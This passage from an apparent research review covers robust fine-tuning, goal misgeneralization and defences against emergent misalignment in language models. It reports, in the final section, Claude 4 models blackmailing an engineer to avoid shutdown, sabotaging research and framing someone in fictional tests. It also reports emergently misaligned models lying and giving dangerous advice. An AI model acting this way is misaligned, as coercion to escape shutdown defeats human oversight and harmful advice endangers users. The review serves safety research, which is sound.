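| Long tasks | 83 | 89.8 | 86.6 | 86.2 |

Plain fine-tuning lowered scores on earlier tasks by at most one point, and it improved success on tasks outside the training sequence by 3 to 6 points. RETAIN and EWC had almost no forgetting to prevent, and both slowed learning. The study did not test unseen versions of the trained tasks, where RETAIN had helped most, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result. But it shows that, as in visual question answering, averaging hurts when fine-tuning does no damage.

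These results look very different from Wołczyk's, where plain fine-tuning with RL was often disastrous. Hu and colleagues credit the combination of a large pretrained model, LoRA and on-policy RL, and found that removing any one of them caused much more forgetting. The starting policies also already succeeded in more than half of their attempts, so they practised the later stages of each task from the start of fine-tuning, which Wołczyk's agents could not do.

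Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *PriorVLA*, preserve the pretrained policy in another way, by keeping a frozen copy of the part that generates movements and training a second copy that can use the frozen copy's internal signals. The table compares this method with full fine-tuning of the same backbone, π₀.₅, on 13 simulated tasks for two-armed robots. The standard amount of data is 50 demonstrations per task, and scores are success rates in percent.

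| Setting | Method | Few demonstrations | Standard | Many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Full fine-tuning | 29 | 67 | 89 |
| Familiar | PriorVLA | 41 | 77 | 88 |
| Unseen | Full fine-tuning | 20 | 42 | 59 |
| Unseen | PriorVLA | 31 | 53 | 65 |

With few or standard demonstrations, PriorVLA gained about as much in familiar settings as in unseen ones, so it may have just learned the tasks better. The last column is better evidence of robustness, because PriorVLA scored six points higher in unseen settings even though it scored one point lower in familiar ones. On real robots with only ten demonstrations per task, it reached 32% in unseen settings, 22 points more than full fine-tuning.

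A single α may also be too coarse when the two models differ more than RETAIN's did. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) tries to restore a robot policy's ability to answer questions by averaging its weights with those of the image-and-text model it came from, which had never learned to control a robot. Using one coefficient for the whole network failed, and so did using one per layer. The method worked only with separate coefficients for finer components of the weights.

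## Tests of whether values survive fine-tuning, rather than skills

Most tests of robust fine-tuning measure whether a model can still do a task when the data changes. A model can also fail by keeping its skills but using them for the wrong purpose. A few studies measure this failure in game-playing agents and language models, though most don't test the methods that worked for CLIP.

### The agent that ran past the coin

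Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it avoids enemies and obstacles and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the team moved it to a random place, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. They argue that it might be more dangerous than incompetence, because the agent can use its skills to reach very bad outcomes.

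In the training levels, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, so scores there could not show which goal the agent had learned. On the altered levels, an agent that had learned to go right would score lower, but so would one that kept dying. Langosco's team therefore counted capability failures, where the agent died or got stuck, separately from goal failures, where it reached the end without the coin.

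An accuracy benchmark doesn't include this second count. If a classifier labels a sketch of a lemon as a tennis ball, the error doesn't show whether the model failed to recognise the shape or recognised it but relied on something else.

The known remedies change the training levels. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of them greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find it anywhere in new levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports some success from concentrating training on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result.

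No published study appears to have tested WiSE-FT or LP-FT on goal misgeneralization. Langosco's agents learned from scratch, so they had no earlier, correct goal to preserve. A simple, direct test of WiSE-FT would be to train an agent with the coin in random places, fine-tune it with the coin always at the right, average the two sets of weights, and count how often the averaged agent runs past a coin.

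The result is hard to predict because protecting skills could make matters worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with one model of how the world works and another of what is rewarded. If the reward model is wrong, improving the world model makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal.

Goals from earlier training can also persist without a method designed to preserve them. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to reach an object of one colour and shape, then trained copies of them to reach another. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. The choices were fairly consistent, since a simple ranking of the objects, fitted to some of the pairs, correctly predicted the more common choice in about 90%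 of the others. Features of the first goal still attracted the agents after the second stage, even when that stage did not reward those features. A preservation method might strengthen this effect, which would help only if the first goal was the right one.

A model soup could also combine agents that look equally good in training but pursue different goals. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that changing only the random seed could switch an agent from following an object's colour to following its shape.

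### Defences against emergent misalignment

Language models provide more direct evidence about whether fine-tuning preserves conduct. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models to write insecure code and found that the models also behaved badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) lists praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice among the results. One partial explanation is that fine-tuning makes the model forget its earlier safety training, in which case preserving the original model should help.

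Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used LoRA to tune it on four datasets of subtly harmful answers, about code, law, medicine and security, and compared four defences:

- A KL penalty discourages changes to the model's output probabilities on the fine-tuning examples.
- LDIFS, a method from work on CLIP, penalizes changes to the model's internal features, measured here at every fifth layer.
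- SafeLoRA compares each part of the finished update with the change that originally turned the base model into a safe chat model. If the two point in sufficiently different directions, it projects that part onto the safe change.
- Interleaving mixes ordinary, harmless chat examples into the training data, here an extra 5%.

The table averages their results over the four datasets, in percent. The second column shows how far the model learned the harmful behaviour in its training data. A defence that blocks this learning might also block useful learning, so the last column shows results on a harmless task, arithmetic in which the symbols have new meanings.

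| Defence | Harmful answers, general questions | Harmful answers, trained subject | Incoherent answers, general questions | Correct answers, altered arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 | 34.0 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| LDIFS | 18.8 | 36.0 | 17.8 | 34.0 |
| SafeLoRA | 10.8 | 20.5 | 3.3 | 31.8 |
| Interleaving | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 | 34.4 |

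The KL penalty removed more than 90% of the broad misalignment but also nearly halved the harmful answers on the trained subject, so part of the improvement may come from the model learning less. Learning less can't explain all of it, because on the code dataset a penalty one-tenth as strong cut harmful answers to general questions from 4.0% to 1.1% without reducing the insecure code.

At full strength, the KL penalty stopped the model from learning the altered arithmetic. In one version of the task, "+" means multiply, so the right answer to 4 + 2 is 8. The original model presumably assigns nearly all its probability to 6, and the penalty is largest when the tuned model gives answers that the original model assigned almost no probability. The penalty did not stop the model from learning to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The model scored zero on these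 before tuning, 41.6% after plain fine-tuning and 44.6% with the penalty. The penalty may therefore be a problem mainly for tasks that contradict the model's earlier training, rather than for all unfamiliar tasks.

LDIFS had almost no effect on any column. Kaczér's team used the strongest of the five settings they tried for the misalignment tests, but the penalty may still have been too weak to restrain the model. The result is therefore poor evidence about whether preserving features can protect conduct. (The arithmetic score comes from a setting ten times weaker.)

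Interleaving had the best balance, removing 87% of the broad misalignment on average without interfering with learning. Its main drawback was that incoherent answers to general questions rose from 19.4% to 26.1% on the security dataset. Unlike the other three methods, it gives the model new examples of good conduct. The KL penalty and interleaving were about as effective on a larger model with 32 billion weights.

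These defences may be less secure than their scores indicate. Kaczér and colleagues cite a study in which a model trained with a KL penalty became broadly misaligned after a little more training without it. Tests with ordinary questions could also miss some misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* reports that after some common interventions, including later training on harmless data, a model can behave well on simple questions but misbehave when a prompt resembles the harmful training data.

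Differences in response length can also make results misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately, but the effect largely disappeared after the researchers evened out response lengths. Anyone who mixes in safe data from another source should check for the same problem.

### Averaging a chat model with its original version

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, used the WiSE-FT formula to protect a model's refusals of harmful requests. They fine-tuned three chat models on harmless data for reasoning, medical advice, coding and software tool use, but the tuned models complied with harmful requests more often than the originals did. Averaging each tuned model with its original often brought compliance close to its earlier level while keeping or improving performance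 on the new task. The team chose the mixing weight α using only held-out data from the new task, so a developer could do the same without a set of harmful requests.

This is good evidence that averaging can preserve some kinds of behaviour, but not that it beats other preservation methods, because Farn's team compared it only with dropout and weight decay. With LoRA, weight decay acts somewhat like a penalty on distance from the original model, but at the team's learning rate of 0.0001 and highest decay setting of 0.5, it would shrink the added weights by at most 2.5% over 500 steps. A stronger distance penalty might have done much better. *SafeMERGE* (2025) reports that merging only selected layers with a separate model tuned for safety gave better results than other defences.

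Refusals are also a narrow measure of values. A model could refuse every request for help with a crime and still pursue the wrong goal on other tasks.

Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, come closer to testing broad conduct. They took LoRA adapters that made models emergently misaligned and mixed them with adapters trained on an unrelated, harmless task. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model tuned on bad medical advice, a mixture with 40% of the harmless adapter kept 10% of the broad misalignment but 37% of the bad medical advice. Across 28 such comparisons, covering four misaligned models and seven mixtures, broad misalignment faded significantly faster than the narrow behaviour in 22 and significantly slower in none.

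They also shrank the harmful additions without mixing anything in, and the effect was in the same direction. For a model tuned with LoRA, this is equivalent to WiSE-FT, because shrinking the additions moves the whole model back toward the original.

A developer would want this for a harmless task, since an unwanted side effect disappears before the new skill does. But if the task is harmful, the averaged model could pass a test of general conduct and still give dangerous medical advice, which creates a false sense of safety.

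Averaging also did not remove misalignment that both models shared. An equal mixture of two misaligned models, one tuned on bad medical advice and the other on risky financial advice, kept 92% to 95% of the broad misalignment. WiSE-FT would also offer little protection if the original model already had the unwanted behaviour.

### Preparing a model for later fine-tuning

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, try to protect a model's conduct before anyone fine-tunes it. They first used GRPO to train Mistral and several sizes of Qwen2.5 for safety, then fine-tuned them on school maths problems from GSM8K. Safety and helpfulness scores fell as the models' outputs moved further from their starting point in KL divergence, which earlier studies had used to predict lost skills. Larger models lost less, but at a divergence of about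 0.3 per token, helpfulness nearly collapsed in every model.

Their remedy, FRPO, trains the original model to keep its reward high even after the worst change that later fine-tuning could make within a given KL divergence. For each prompt, this amounts to maximizing

−λ · ln E[e^(−r/λ)]

where r is the reward for a response, E is the average over the model's responses, and λ controls how heavily poor responses count. When λ is very large, the formula gives the ordinary average reward, as in GRPO.

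In a hypothetical example, one model receives a reward of 1 on nine responses out of ten and 0 on the tenth, while another always receives 0.85. The first has the higher average reward, 0.9, but with λ = 0.2 the formula gives it a score of only 0.45, compared with 0.85 for the second. FRPO favours the more consistent model because later fine-tuning can easily make a bad response more common if the model already gives it sometimes.

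A suitable λ is roughly σ/√(2ρ), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward and ρ is the largest KL divergence to guard against. In safety training σ was about 0.07, which gives a λ of 0.35 for ρ = 0.02 and 0.09 for ρ = 0.3, and the team used 0.2.

After further fine-tuning on GSM8K or Alpaca, models trained with FRPO refused more harmful requests than those trained with GRPO. Less learning during fine-tuning does not explain the difference, since the Mistral model trained with FRPO then scored 56.2% on GSM8K and the one trained with GRPO scored 55.5%.

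FRPO also protected skills. The team trained a Qwen model on maths and then tuned it on code, with these results:

| First-stage training | Maths before code tuning | Maths after | Coding after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0 | 42.3 | 62.5 |
| FRPO, λ = 2 | 73.0 | 64.5 | 62.4 |

λ = 2 was the best of seven values, but every value from 0.1 to 4 beat GRPO by at least 11 points after code tuning. The gain therefore doesn't depend on a lucky choice.

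Sabbaghi's team also tried sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights that still work well after small changes. It preserved safety better than GRPO alone, but less well than FRPO. This fits the earlier evidence that distance between weights is a poor measure of how much behaviour has changed. But FRPO has to be part of the original model's training, so it can't help a developer who starts from a finished model. It also protects only against fine-tuning that stays within the chosen divergence.

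### Improving a test without improving conduct

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct misconduct in its Claude models. In fictional workplace tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged a competitor's research or framed someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things in 22% of trials.

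The team first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, but this lowered the rate only to 15%. Rewriting the responses to include better ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%. But training on these dilemmas did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits. The test had become a worse measure of the model's general conduct, much as a high score on one shifted dataset can be a poor predictor of performance on another.

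A dataset of about 3 million tokens, in which Claude gave careful advice to users facing ethical dilemmas, produced the same improvement on the original test as the largest set of test-like dilemmas, which had 85 million tokens. It also produced the best overall result in the audits. The reasoning in the responses mattered a great deal. When the team left out the step in which Claude revised its advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misconduct rate on the original test was 19%.

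Kutasov and colleagues conclude that Claude's safety training had covered mostly ordinary chats, and that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on patterns from pretraining, including stories about badly behaved AIs. If so, pulling the weights back toward the pretrained model could restore the behaviour developers want to remove. Pulling them toward a safety-trained model would be better, but only for situations its training had covered.

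The team also changed what the model learned before its chat training. Adding documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it was a weak test of whether good values survive training that pushes against them. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards.
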